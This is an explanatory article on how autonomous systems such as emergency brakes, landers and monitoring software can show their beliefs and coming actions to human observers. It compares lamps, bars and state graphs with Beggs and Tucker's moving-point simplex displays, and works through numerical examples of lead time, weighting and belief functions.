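# Displaying an autonomous system's internal state to human observers: continuous and discrete indicators

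## What does it mean to display a system's internal state?

Autonomous systems are machines and computer programs that act without a person telling them when to, such as a car that brakes without its driver, an autopilot that changes its own settings or security software that locks an account. People who use, oversee or are near such systems often need to know what the system is about to do, so designers add displays such as lamps, text labels, dials, bars and sounds. Some displays switch between a few fixed messages, while others change smoothly with the system's calculations.

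An automatic emergency brake illustrates the difference. Suppose a car is closing on a stopped van. Many times a second, its computer uses camera and radar readings to estimate the probability, between 0 and 1, of a collision if nobody brakes. The car brakes by itself once this estimate reaches 0.9. The table gives invented figures for the last four seconds, including the readings of three indicators that a dashboard might have.

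| Time | Estimated chance of collision | Lamp | Three-step light | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 | monitoring | safe | 11% full |
| 1 s | 0.25 | monitoring | safe | 28% full |
| 2 s | 0.45 | monitoring | caution | 50% full |
| 3 s | 0.70 | monitoring | danger | 78% full |
| 4 s | 0.90 | braking | danger | full |

A driver who has only the lamp sees the same word until the car brakes, and learns that it is braking only when they would feel the jolt anyway. A driver with the bar sees it half full after two seconds and more than three-quarters full after three, and can guess that it will be full about a second later. The lead time, which is the interval between when an observer could first predict an action and the action itself, is zero with the lamp.

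The estimate in the second column is the system's *belief*. *On human-centred security* (Beggs, Tucker and Wang, 2024) uses this word for a system's interpretation of its monitoring data in light of its objectives, which does not imply that the brake is conscious. "Monitoring" and "braking" are *modes*, which the paper defines as parts of a system with their own objectives, data, algorithms and limits. The car reads its sensors without applying the brakes in monitoring mode, and controls the brake pressure in braking mode. The lamp is a mode label because it shows the current mode and changes only when the mode does. The value 0.9 is a *threshold*, and so are the lower values at which the three-step light changes, since a threshold can trigger a warning as well as an action. Braking is an *intervention*, an action that the system itself decides to take.

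The system also has a *plan*, meaning what it is set to do next. Here the plan is simply to brake at 0.9, but systems with the same belief can have different plans. Suppose the designers program the computer not to intervene when the driver is already pressing the pedal hard. Two cars could then have the same belief, 0.85 and rising, while only one is about to intervene. A system's *internal state* consists of its belief, its plan and whatever else inside it determines its next move.

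A display may show what the system is doing, what it estimates, or what it will do next. The lamp shows what the system is doing, while the bar shows an estimate. The bar also hints at the next action, but only because the designers put its end at the braking threshold. If they had drawn the same estimate on a plain scale from 0 to 1, with no mark at 0.9, a driver who saw a reading of 0.7 could tell that the computer had detected a possible hazard, but not how close the car was to braking.

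A display's content is a separate choice from whether it is continuous or discrete. A turn signal has only two states, on and off, and doesn't show why the driver wants to turn, but it lets everyone behind anticipate the turn. A brake pressure gauge moves smoothly but shows only the current pressure. This complicates any comparison between continuous and discrete displays. For example, a test that compares a smooth bar showing the system's belief with a lamp showing its current mode changes both the form of the display and its content.

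Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide the content differently. Their model, from the US Army Research Laboratory, has three levels. The first covers an agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning and constraints, and the third its projections, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. Grouping the current state with the proposed action suits a military planner, who reads both off one screen. It obscures the distinction that matters for the brake, because the lamp shows the current state but not the proposed action. Their point about operators who are short of time does carry over well. Such operators may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasoning, and every extra item on the screen is one more thing to read.

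### Continuous, graded and discrete displays

In a continuous display, position, size or colour varies smoothly with some internal quantity. This continuity is useful because a small change in the system's state produces only a small change in the display. Beggs and colleagues use this property when they draw a system's belief as a point moving along a line towards an intervention. A graded display, like the three-step light, has a few ordered steps. The order is informative because a driver who sees "caution" knows that it lies between "safe" and "danger". Mode labels often have no such order, so a driver who sees "lane keeping" can't tell from the label whether "parking" or "cruise" comes next.

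Telling these apart by looks alone is risky. *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019) describes a "confidence bar" built for a driving simulator study at the University of Iowa, in which the car steered itself. The paper calls the bar a continuous display. A bar can take any length, but this one had only three settings. It was full and green while the system's confidence in its lane keeping was high, and it turned yellow and shorter when the system began to lose track of a lane line. Five seconds later it dropped to its minimum, in red, as the car issued a takeover request, a signal asking the human to resume control. *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving* (Shull, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) calls the feedback "3-stage", which is the better description because the bar was a graded display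 in the terms used above.

The comparison group in Iowa saw an unchanging green road symbol until a red steering wheel replaced it at the takeover request. Those drivers received no information about the system's confidence, so if the groups had behaved differently, the extra information could have explained the difference just as well as the form of the display.

Slow updating has the same effect as having few levels. If the braking bar refreshed every two seconds, the driver in the example would see only three readings, 11%, 50% and full, on a scale that could have shown a hundred. Every digital display changes in steps, but observers can still see which way the quantity is heading, and how fast, if the steps are small and frequent enough.

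Even a smooth bar may not show at a glance whether a value is rising or falling, because a half-full bar looks the same in both cases. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing current data against past data to reveal the direction and speed of change. A faint trail behind the end of the bar would show both. They also recommend icons, numbers and categories for simple, fairly certain situations, graphs and other continuous displays for complex, uncertain ones, and probably a mixture where things change quickly. They drew this rule from a review of 120 articles and revised it with comments from practising designers. The advice is sensible, but they did not test whether following it helps people predict a machine's actions better.

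### A wrong display and a wrong system

Display reliability is how closely a display reflects the quantities the system actually uses to decide. Automation reliability is how often the system itself is right or works as intended. Either can be high while the other is low.

Suppose the sun is low and a car's automation mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. Its belief that there is an obstacle rises to 0.9, the bar on the display fills to match, and the car brakes hard on an empty road. The display has still worked correctly, because it accurately showed the system's mistaken belief. A driver watching the bar would have seen the braking coming, and by looking up at the road might have seen that it was a mistake. Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the computed belief in their own system, which sorts people who have come to the attention of the police, only approximates the truth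 because any process makes errors.

Now suppose the brake works perfectly, but the dashboard bar shows only the distance to the vehicle in front, while the brake uses both distance and closing speed. In a traffic queue, two metres behind a lorry, the bar stays nearly full for ten minutes although the brake does not need to act. On an open road, the car approaches the stopped van at 100 kilometres per hour. The brakes come on at 60 metres, about two seconds from impact, when the bar is still well short of full. The bar moves smoothly, but observers cannot use it to predict when the car will brake.

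That is why Beggs and colleagues name two keys to transparency, continuity and reliability. They contrast their moving point with an ordinary progress bar, which only estimates how long a task will take. The point is supposed to show the interpretation of the data that the control system is using to make its decision. An engineer can check this by comparing the display with the system's internal records. Checking the automation requires a separate comparison of those records with what happened on the road, since neither result can be inferred from the other.

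### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Psychologists call a person's knowledge of what is going on around them *situation awareness*. Endsley's 1995 theory, which Chen and colleagues take as a starting point, divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen shortly. Scholtz gives examples from driving in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002). A driver perceives the surrounding cars, comprehends that one has just changed lanes or sped up, and projects whether the car in front is likely to move into the far left lane. Experimenters measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking participants about the simulated situation.

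With the braking bar, perceiving means seeing that it is 78% full, comprehending means knowing that the computer now rates a collision as likely, and projecting means expecting the car to brake in about a second. People can fail at comprehension. In aircraft cockpits, the best-known form of this failure is mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode does.

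*Anticipation* is a correct prediction of what the system will do and when. It is the most demanding for the observer. Besides the current reading and its meaning, the driver needs the rate of change, the position of the threshold, and some reason to think that the trend will continue, which the dashboard doesn't show. If the van pulls away, the estimate falls and the car never brakes, so a driver who predicted braking will be wrong despite having read the display perfectly. Mistakes in prediction are also harder to catch than misreadings. An observer can look at a bar again, but can check a prediction only when the system acts or fails to act, which may be too late to do anything about it.

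Perception is probably not a harder skill than understanding or prediction, even though Scholtz cites research on pilots that traced 76% of errors in situation awareness to problems in perceiving the information they needed. A pilot who never saw an indicator couldn't understand it or predict from it. A display that would support excellent predictions is therefore of little use to someone looking elsewhere.

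### Trust

An observer who can predict what a system will do may still not know how far to depend on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when things are uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Calibration is how closely that trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. In Lee and See's example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

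Attitudes are hard to observe, so a practical version of *trust calibration* compares how much people rely on a system with how reliable it is. Chen and colleagues relay a useful distinction for two-state alerts: a person *complies* with an alert by acting when it comes on, and *relies* on it by taking no precautions while it stays off. A driver who reads messages on a phone while the lamp shows "monitoring" is relying on the brake in this sense, whether or not they would say they trust it.

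A better display should not always raise trust. Chen and colleagues insist that if the system is unreliable and the display makes that plain, people should trust it less. People can also have well-calibrated trust in a system without being able to anticipate its actions, and the reverse. A driver may know from experience that the brake works nineteen times in twenty but have no idea when it will next come on. Another driver may predict every intervention to the second and still trust the brake far too much, because it has never missed anything on the roads they normally use.

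### Operators, supervisors and bystanders

How useful a prediction is depends on what the person can do with it. Scholtz distinguishes five roles people play around a robot, including a mechanic, who adjusts its hardware, and a teammate, who works alongside it. The other three matter most for anticipation.

The operator may have to take over. In partly automated cars the operator is the driver, whom Gaspar and colleagues describe as the fallback when the automation reaches its limits or fails. They borrow terms for the driver's condition. A driver is "in the loop" when controlling the car and watching the road, "on the loop" when only watching, and "out of the loop" when doing neither. Within the lead time, a driver who is out of the loop has to notice the display, look up, work out what is happening and get hold of the wheel.

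A supervisor watches the system and can stop it. Scholtz compares the job to coaching a student driver from somewhere else, and envisages the supervisor passing a problem to the right person rather than fixing it. Other supervisors have only a stop button. Either way, the supervisor has to judge whether the coming action is a mistake, so they need some view of the belief behind the plan as well as the plan itself. They may also be watching several machines at once, and twenty moving bars could easily be harder to monitor than twenty labels of which one has just changed.

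The bystander has no controls and can only react, by stepping back, slowing down or swerving, but still needs some idea of how the machine will behave because they share its space. Scholtz expected operators and supervisors to have a specialised display, but wrote that bystanders "certainly will not". A cyclist following the car in the example cannot see the bar on its dashboard and has to rely on the brake lights, which come on when the braking starts.

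## How can a system's changing beliefs be drawn as a moving point?

A bar is enough for an emergency brake, which decides only when to act. Many systems also choose what to do, so an observer needs to know which action is coming as well as when. Edwin Beggs and John Tucker of Swansea University devised a way to draw such a choice as a point moving along a line or within a triangle or solid figure. Beggs and Tucker (2021) first set out the idea in *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions*, for machines such as cars and space probes, and Beggs and Tucker (2022) gave the full mathematics in the journal version. In 2024, they and Victoria Wang applied the idea to security systems, including some that monitor people.

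### A line from judging to intervening

Beggs and colleagues call their smallest example a simple trigger. It is a vertical line whose top represents a mode in which the system assesses the situation from monitoring data, and whose bottom represents a mode in which it intervenes. The system turns its data into a number, which the display plots as a point on the line. The point moves down as the case for intervening grows. It passes a threshold at which the system warns people, then another that triggers the change of mode. The intervention begins when the point reaches the bottom.

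The braking bar is the same line laid on its side. A bar that is 78% full means that the estimate has covered 78% of the distance from zero to the threshold, not that the car has a 78% chance of braking.

In the simple trigger, the line is itself a mode, whereas in most diagrams of machines a line between two boxes just means that the machine can jump from one to the other. The system can stay on the line for a long time, updating its assessment, before it either acts or returns to the top. Anyone watching can see how the decision is going. According to Beggs and colleagues, if the point is near the top, the observer knows that the system does not intend to intervene, because the display shows the system's own assessment. This is true only at the moment the observer looks, since the point could cross the whole line in a fraction of a second if a child steps out from behind a parked car.

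Beggs and Tucker's two conditions for transparency are continuity, which lets an observer estimate when the point will arrive, and reliability, which makes that estimate useful. They also want engineers to design the system using the same drawing that people will later watch, rather than add one after the system is finished. This is demanding, because an engineer who fits a bar to existing brake software must first find out what the software bases its decisions on, and may discover that no single number captures it.

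### Basic modes and joint modes

Beggs and Tucker introduce longer sequences with a Mars lander, simplified to five modes. The lander fires its engines to leave orbit, enters the atmosphere behind a heat shield, deploys a parachute, descends under it and finally jettisons it. They draw the three brief modes (leaving orbit, deploying the parachute and jettisoning it) as points, and the two much longer ones (atmospheric entry and the parachute descent) as lines connecting those points. A marker travels along the resulting line during the descent, and they suggest that this display would reassure any passengers that the landing was on schedule.

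Beggs and Tucker leave open what moves the marker. If a clock moves it, the marker will reach "deploy parachute" on schedule even if the lander is far too high. To meet the reliability condition, the marker would have to follow whatever the lander uses to decide when to release the parachute, such as its estimates of height and speed. Beggs and Tucker cite the wreckage of two probes, Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli, as evidence of how much the timing matters.

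The lines have a general meaning in their model. A *basic mode* is a single way of operating, such as normal driving. A *joint mode* combines two or more basic modes. When a system changes from a basic mode α to another one β, it passes through the joint mode {α, β}, in which it is still doing α but has data suggesting that it will need to change to β:

{α} → {α, β} → {β}

If there are several candidate modes, the system first enters a larger joint mode that contains all of them, then narrows the choice. The joint mode makes anticipation possible because the display can show it between "driving" and "braking".

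A joint mode needs data and procedures of its own, in addition to those of the modes it combines. Beggs and Tucker describe a hospital patient who has one disease and begins to show signs of another. The staff then run the tests for both diseases and also watch for complications that would not arise in a patient with only one.

The paper's example of avoiding a collision shows how joint modes fit together. A driver sees children playing with a ball beside the road, then the ball rolls out, and then a child runs after it. The five basic modes are normal driving, collision warning, braking, steering left and steering right. As the driver's unease grows, the point moves along a line from normal driving to collision warning. The line ends at a corner shared by two triangles. One triangle's corners are collision warning, braking and steering left. The other has steering right in place of steering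 left.

While the point is inside a triangle, the car only gathers information and prepares, because unnecessary swerving is also dangerous. A point close to the warning corner means the car has little reason to act. When the point reaches the far edge, between "brake" and "steer left", the car takes avoiding action, and the point's position along that edge gives the proportions of braking and steering. No line joins "steer left" to "steer right", because a car cannot do both. The shape therefore shows an observer which combinations of actions are possible, even before the point moves.

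### From lines to solid figures

Mathematicians call these shapes *simplices*. A point is a 0-simplex, a line between two points is a 1-simplex, a filled-in triangle is a 2-simplex and a solid tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular sides, is a 3-simplex. Each step up adds one corner. Any one or more of a simplex's corners span a simplex called a *face*, and the whole simplex counts as a face of itself. A *simplicial complex* is a collection of simplices that meet only along shared faces, like the two triangles in the driving example. It must also contain every face of every simplex in it. In the model, each face is a mode. The corners are the basic modes, and the lines, triangles and solids are the joint ones.

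Beggs and colleagues use a tetrahedron for emergency services. Its corners are incoming calls, police, ambulance and fire. A notification arrives about a possible attack, disturbance or vehicle collision, and the system has to decide which services to send. The number of modes is easy to count:

| Kind of face | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 4 | police |
| Line | 6 | police and ambulance |
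| Triangle | 4 | police, ambulance and fire |
| Solid | 1 | all four together |

A tetrahedron has 15 parts (four corners, six edges, four triangular faces and the solid interior), one for each of the 2⁴ − 1 non-empty selections of its corners. The interior is the mode in which the system gathers all the available information and assesses the response. If the point reaches the triangle opposite the "incoming calls" corner, all three services go. A point on the edge between police and ambulance means sending those two. If the report turns out to be wrong, the point can return to the corner where it began.

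A designer needs only four basic modes to get fifteen, but the tetrahedron that represents them is awkward to show on a flat screen. Someone looking at it from one side can't tell a point near the front from one directly behind it. Adding a fifth basic mode that could overlap with all the others would require a fourth dimension.

Many real cases are easier to draw because most modes never overlap. Beggs and colleagues' system for sorting people who come to the attention of the police has 27 modes (7 corners, 12 lines, 7 triangles and one tetrahedron), but its diagram fits on a page. When five options compete at once, five bars side by side would probably be easier to read than a moving point, though an observer would have to follow five movements instead of one.

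### Turning data into a position

To place the point, the system has to convert its data into coordinates. Its *state space*, S, is the set of all conditions it could be in. For a car, one state s would include its position, speed, tyre pressure and engine temperature. Each basic mode a has a region Uₐ of the state space, containing the states in which that mode is relevant. The regions must form a *cover*, meaning that every possible state falls in at least one of them, even if it is only a region labelled "no concerns".

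Regions may overlap. For example, an engine can overheat while a collision is approaching. Where two regions overlap, their modes have a joint mode, and the complex gains a line between them. Where three overlap, it gains a triangle. Mathematicians call this complex the *nerve* of the cover. "Steer left" and "steer right" have no line between them because no state belongs to both regions.

Knowing the region isn't enough, as Beggs and Tucker explain with the overheating engine. The driver may need to visit a garage some time next week, or to stop at once. Each mode therefore gets a weight φₐ(s), a number between 0 and 1 for how much it matters in state s. The weights must follow two rules. A mode's weight is zero in any state outside its region, and in every state the weights of all the modes add up to 1. A set of weights that obeys both is a *partition of unity*. If eₐ is the corner of the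 figure that stands for mode a, the position of the point is

φ(s) = Σ φₐ(s) eₐ

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the modes". The formula gives a weighted average of the corners. φ(s) is the point where a weightless triangle would balance if the three weights hung from its corners.

When one mode has all the weight, the point is at that mode's corner. When two modes share the weight, the point is on the line between their corners, and when three share it, the point is inside the triangle their corners form. The modes with non-zero weights determine which face the point is on, and the sizes of the weights determine where on that face it is.

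The two rules do not guarantee that the point moves smoothly. Beggs and Tucker treat continuity as an extra condition that a designer can impose on φ, and a careless choice of weights could make the point jump across the figure after a tiny change in the data. They also point out that nobody could write down the full state space of a car in a city. In practice, each mode computes the weights from its own data, and when the system switches modes, both modes' calculations should put the point in the same place.

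Before a belief can be plotted, someone has to turn the evidence into numbers. In the police example, Beggs and colleagues score concern about each person as a weighted sum of evidence from phone calls, emails and social media posts, divided by a preset level and capped at 1. A similar score for opportunity adds up the events the person has attended, weighted by each event's profile or how easy it would be to attack. A third number tracks the investigation's progress and is the largest of the concern score, the opportunity score and the fraction of checks completed.

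Suppose officers have finished 27 of 54 checks, the concern score is 0.8, and the opportunity score is 0.3. Progress is then 0.8, although half the checks remain, because strong evidence can end the process early. But the 0.8 depends heavily on the preset level. If officials had set that level twice as high, the same calls and posts would have produced a concern score of 0.4 and a progress score of 0.5. A smooth, accurate display of these numbers would show how the system reached its decision, but not that the preset level was sensible.

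### Monitoring an offender, with numbers

Beggs and colleagues also apply the model to monitoring offenders. Suppose a court has told a man to stay sober and keep away from certain places. A tag produces two readings between 0 and 1, one for signs of alcohol and one for how close he is to breaking the location rule. The model has three basic modes: "no problem", "alcohol" and "location".

Readings below 0.25 are normal, and readings above 0.75 are as serious as the system needs to distinguish. A simple formula stretches the range in between:

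rescaled reading = clip((x − 0.25) / 0.5, 0, 1)

Here x is the original reading, and "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. An alcohol reading of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.7, and a location reading of 0.4 becomes 0.3.

These two numbers add up to 1 only by coincidence, and "no problem" needs a share too. One way is to give "no problem" a weight of 1 minus the larger rescaled reading, and to divide the rest between alcohol and location in proportion to their readings. This weighting is an illustration, not the authors' formula. "No problem" gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.30. Dividing the remaining 0.70 in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 gives alcohol 0.49 and location 0.21. The point is at (0.30, 0.49, 0.21), inside the triangle and closest to the alcohol corner.

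The table follows the same man through an evening.

| Time | Alcohol reading | Location reading | Weights: no problem, alcohol, location | Where the point is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1, 0, 0 | "no problem" corner |
| 19:30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | line from "no problem" to "alcohol" |
| 20:00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.49, 0.21 | inside the triangle |
| 20:30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20, 0.64, 0.16 | inside the triangle |
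| 21:00 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | line from "alcohol" to "location" |

If the system intervenes when the weight on "no problem" reaches zero, it acts at 21:00. By 19:30, a supervisor watching the triangle could have seen the point leave its corner and move mostly towards "alcohol", and so could have expected a call about drinking rather than location. A label naming the current mode would have been the same at 20:00 and 20:30, although the weight on "no problem" had dropped by a third.

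The triangle can also mislead. Suppose the alcohol reading stays at 0.6 while the location reading rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The weights change from (0.30, 0.70, 0) to (0.30, 0.49, 0.21), so the point moves away from the alcohol corner. A supervisor might conclude that the man was sobering up, when he had only walked towards a forbidden area. Any partition of unity can have this effect, because the weights are shares of a fixed total and one can't grow unless others shrink. Showing the two original readings next to the triangle would prevent this mistake.

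The point's position also depends on the designer's choice of formula. An equally reasonable rule would set the weight on "no problem" by multiplying 0.3 by 0.7, the amounts by which the rescaled readings fall short of 1. That gives 0.21 instead of 0.30, and the same readings would put the point at about (0.21, 0.55, 0.24), noticeably closer to an intervention. Neither position is correct in itself, but to predict the system's behavior, the supervisor needs to see the same weights that the system compares with its thresholds.

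### A point that controls a car

Beggs and Tucker show this link between display and decision in one detailed example, a racing car. The track is a straight followed by a curve, and the car should take the straight at 120 kilometres per hour and the curve at 80. Its basic modes are "straight" and "curve", so the complex is a single line with a joint mode in the middle.

On a track 1,600 metres long, the weight on "curve" would be zero for the first 600 metres. It would then rise steadily to reach 1 at the 1,000-metre mark. In the joint mode, the car's speed is

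speed = 80t + 120(1 − t)

where t is the weight on "curve". At 800 metres t is 0.5 and the car does 100. At 900 metres t is 0.75 and it does 90. An observer who sees the point three-quarters of the way along the line can work out both the car's speed and how soon it will enter the curve mode. A display of t is bound to be reliable in Beggs and Tucker's sense, because the program uses t to set the speed.

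In this case, however, the observer gains little from the display, because the weight depends only on how far the car has gone. A map of the track with a moving dot would be just as informative. Beggs and Tucker call it a toy example that is not meant to be practical. The display would be more useful when the system combines many readings that an observer couldn't combine in their head, as a car does when it judges whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

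The racing car also monitors whether its current mode is still suitable. For each mode X, Beggs and Tucker add up the weights of the basic modes in X and treat the total as the system's belief that X can handle the situation. Above the higher of two thresholds, the mode is in its "comfort zone" and the system doesn't need to change modes. Below the lower threshold, the mode is in a "panic zone", where it may no longer control the system properly and the system urgently needs to find another. Between the thresholds, a crisis is growing and the system looks for a larger mode to move to.

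For the straight mode, the levels are 0.9 and 0.6. On the 1,600-metre track, the car would leave its comfort zone at 640 metres, when it should switch to the joint mode. If it failed to switch, it would enter the panic zone at 760 metres. The gap gives the program time to make the change, and would give an observer time too if the display marked both levels.

### How confident is the system in its list of options?

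When the weights always add up to 1, a point at the centre of the triangle could mean either that the evidence divides evenly among the three options or that there is hardly any evidence. To tell these apart, Beggs and colleagues use the theory of *belief functions*, a generalisation of probability that the mathematician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among individual options. A belief function can also assign part of the total to a group of options without saying which member of the group is right. Suppose that the offender's tag could be faulty, which makes a fourth option outside the triangle. The evidence might divide up as follows:

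- 0.4 points to alcohol alone.
- 0.2 points to "no problem" alone.
- 0.2 points to either alcohol or location, without distinguishing them.
- 0.2 is uninformative, and fits all four options.

The *belief* in an option is the total evidence that points to it alone. For a group, it is all the evidence that points somewhere inside the group. The *plausibility* of an option is the total evidence compatible with it, which equals 1 minus the belief that the answer lies elsewhere. For alcohol, the belief is 0.4 and the plausibility is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The gap between them measures how much the system doesn't know.

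| Option | Belief | Plausibility | Weight on the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Alcohol | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Location | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Beggs and colleagues place the point by dividing each option's plausibility by the total for the options in the figure, here 1.6, so that the weights add up to 1. This method is called the plausibility transform. According to *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018), Voorbraak developed it to save computation. With four options, a belief function may have to store weights for all 15 possible groups, while a point needs only four numbers. The same survey reports that Cobb and Shenoy later supported the transform because it fits well with Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine separate bodies of evidence. Merging the evidence from two sensors and then computing the point gives the same result as computing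 a point for each sensor and then merging the points.

*The intersection probability* (2022) describes a rival method by Philippe Smets, in which a system makes decisions with the *pignistic* probability. This splits each piece of shared evidence equally among the options it fits. With the evidence above, the point would be at about (0.26, 0.58, 0.16), which gives location 0.16 instead of 0.25. Either picture would be reasonable, but a system that decided by Smets's method and displayed plausibilities would be showing its supervisor numbers that it didn't use.

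The point alone still doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so Beggs and colleagues also display a second number, Bel(X). This is the system's belief that the right answer is somewhere in X, the set of all options in the figure. In the example, X consists of "no problem", "alcohol" and "location". All of the belief except the uninformative 0.2 falls within that set, so Bel(X) is 0.8.

Suppose the tag then runs a self-test and finds strong signs of a fault. Half the total now goes to the fault, which halves each of the four earlier amounts. The plausibilities of the three options in the triangle also halve, so their proportions stay the same and the point does not move. Bel(X), however, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A supervisor who saw only the triangle would still think the man had probably been drinking, while one who also saw Bel(X) would know to check the tag.

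The same number can indicate that a system's methods no longer suit its situation. Beggs and Tucker describe a controller for a pendulum whose formula works only for small swings. As something pushes the pendulum harder and the swings grow, the formula becomes less accurate. They want the program to signal this by lowering its belief in its own mode before the controller fails. When Bel(X) falls, an observer has reason to distrust the point's position, and possibly to expect a change of mode that the picture doesn't show.

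However, Bel(X) can fall only if the designers have included a possibility outside X, because in the usual version of the theory the belief in the complete list of options is always 1. If they had not thought of a faulty tag, the system would have assigned all its evidence to drinking, location and "no problem", and would have shown complete confidence that one of those three was correct.

### Comparison with a state graph

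Engineers usually draw modes as a *state graph*, with a box or dot, called a vertex, for each mode and arrows for the permitted changes. A live version would highlight the current vertex, and the highlight would jump to another when the mode changed. The Mars lander's graph would have five vertices. The collision-avoidance example would need 13, one for each of its 5 corners, 6 lines and 2 triangles.

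Beggs and colleagues conclude that this hopping between vertices has no predictive value. The highlighted vertex shows which mode the system is in, but nothing on the graph changes as the system gets closer to leaving that mode. They argue that a moving point lets an observer estimate what the system is about to do and when. In 2021, Beggs and Tucker made a more cautious case for continuous movement, writing that situations close together in the environment will "hopefully" be close together in the picture.

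The claim is right for a brake lamp that reads "monitoring" until the car brakes, but it is too strong in general. A traffic light switches between a few colours, yet drivers who see amber after green know that red is next. The lander's modes come in a fixed order, so observers who see "atmospheric entry" highlighted can predict that the parachute will follow. A graph is least helpful for predicting when the system will change state, and which state comes next when several arrows leave the same vertex.

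A graph can also include the missing information. In a *hybrid automaton*, a common engineering model that Beggs and Tucker contrast with their own, each vertex can contain equations for quantities that vary smoothly, and each arrow can have a condition that must hold before the system follows it. A display could show how close each condition was to being met. This would also follow the advice of Jalaeian and colleagues to show the current mode and the conditions under which the system will leave it. A moving point needs marked thresholds to show those conditions. Much of the advantage that Beggs and colleagues claim for their figures therefore seems to come from plotting a live quantity, which other drawings could also do. The figures do have a distinct advantage when actions can combine, because one point can then show how the system is dividing its weight among several options.

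This proposal is still theoretical. Beggs and colleagues illustrate it with scenarios and call for case studies, which would show whether engineers can build working systems around such figures. To find out whether the figures help people, experimenters would also have to stop the point partway, ask observers what the system will do next and when, and compare their answers with those of people who watched a state graph.

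## When does a moving display let an observer predict the next action?

Beggs and colleagues claim that a continuously moving point lets an observer estimate when a system will act. Simple arithmetic shows how much warning the point could give. If the belief keeps rising at its present rate, then

time to action = (threshold − belief) / rate of change

In an invented example, an emergency brake's belief stands at 0.40, a warning lamp lights when it reaches 0.60, and the car brakes when it reaches 0.90. If the belief rises by 0.05 per second, the lamp lights after 4 seconds and the car brakes after 10, so the lamp gives the observer 6 seconds of lead time.

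| How the belief changes | Time until the car brakes | Lead time with the warning lamp | Longest possible lead time with a bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises by 0.05 per second | 10 s | 6 s | 10 s |
| rises by 0.30 per second | 1.7 s | 1.0 s | 1.7 s |
| jumps from 0.40 to 0.95 | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

The last column is an upper limit, because the driver has to watch the bar for a while to judge its speed. Suppose that takes one second. With the slow rise, the driver can predict the braking 9 seconds ahead, 3 seconds sooner than with the lamp. With the fast rise, the lamp lights after 0.7 seconds, before the driver has judged the bar's speed. So the bar adds the most warning when the driver already has plenty of time.

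The bar's speed also shows a driver whether the car will brake in six seconds or in one, whereas the lamp looks the same in both cases.

Neither display helps when the car's belief jumps, as it might when the camera first picks out an unlit cyclist. The belief can change suddenly even if the display is continuous. A designer could make the bar rise smoothly to 0.95 over two seconds, but the car would already be braking while the bar filled.

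### Reading the rate

The formula assumes a steady rise, which is often wrong. In the earlier example of a car closing on a stopped van, the belief rose by a different amount from one second to the next. A driver who assumed that each second's rise would continue would have made these predictions:

| Time | Belief | Rise in the last second | Predicted time to braking | Actual time to braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
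| 1 s | 0.25 | 0.15 | 4.3 s | 3 s |
| 2 s | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.3 s | 2 s |
| 3 s | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.8 s | 1 s |

The driver's earliest prediction would be the most useful, but it is the least accurate. The driver also overestimates how much time is left, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

Noise makes the rate even harder to judge. Suppose random sensor errors typically shift each reading by 0.02, and the belief is rising by 0.05 per second. An observer who compares two readings one second apart will typically misjudge the rise by about 0.03 (0.02 × √2). At the second reading, the car is 9 seconds from braking, but the observer could easily estimate anywhere from 6 to 21 seconds. If the readings are four seconds apart, the car is 6 seconds from braking at the second reading, and the estimate falls between about 5 and 7 seconds. By then, however, the belief has reached 0.60 and the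 warning lamp has come on.

Designers can steady a jittery bar by averaging recent readings, but the bar then lags behind the current reading. If it showed the mean of the last four seconds, it would run two seconds behind a steady rise and would read only 0.80 when the car braked. The display would stay reliable only if the brake also used the averaged number, which would make the car brake later.

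The format of the display also affects how well people can read a value or a trend. François, Osiurak and colleagues (2016), in *Analogue versus digital speedometer*, tested 18 truck drivers in a simulator with an eye-tracker recording their gaze. With a digital speedometer, the drivers read the exact speed faster, with less distraction and less reported effort. They were also more efficient at judging whether they were above or below 50 kilometres per hour. With an analogue dial, they were faster and less distracted when judging whether the speed was rising or falling. They preferred the digital version overall.

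To predict an action, an observer must read both the value and its trend. The truck drivers, however, only had to detect the direction of change, which is easier than judging its rate. Digits show trends poorly, partly because a changing value may not stay on screen long enough to read. *Dynamic Visual Displays* (2024), a set of King Saud University course slides, recommends digits only for values that do.

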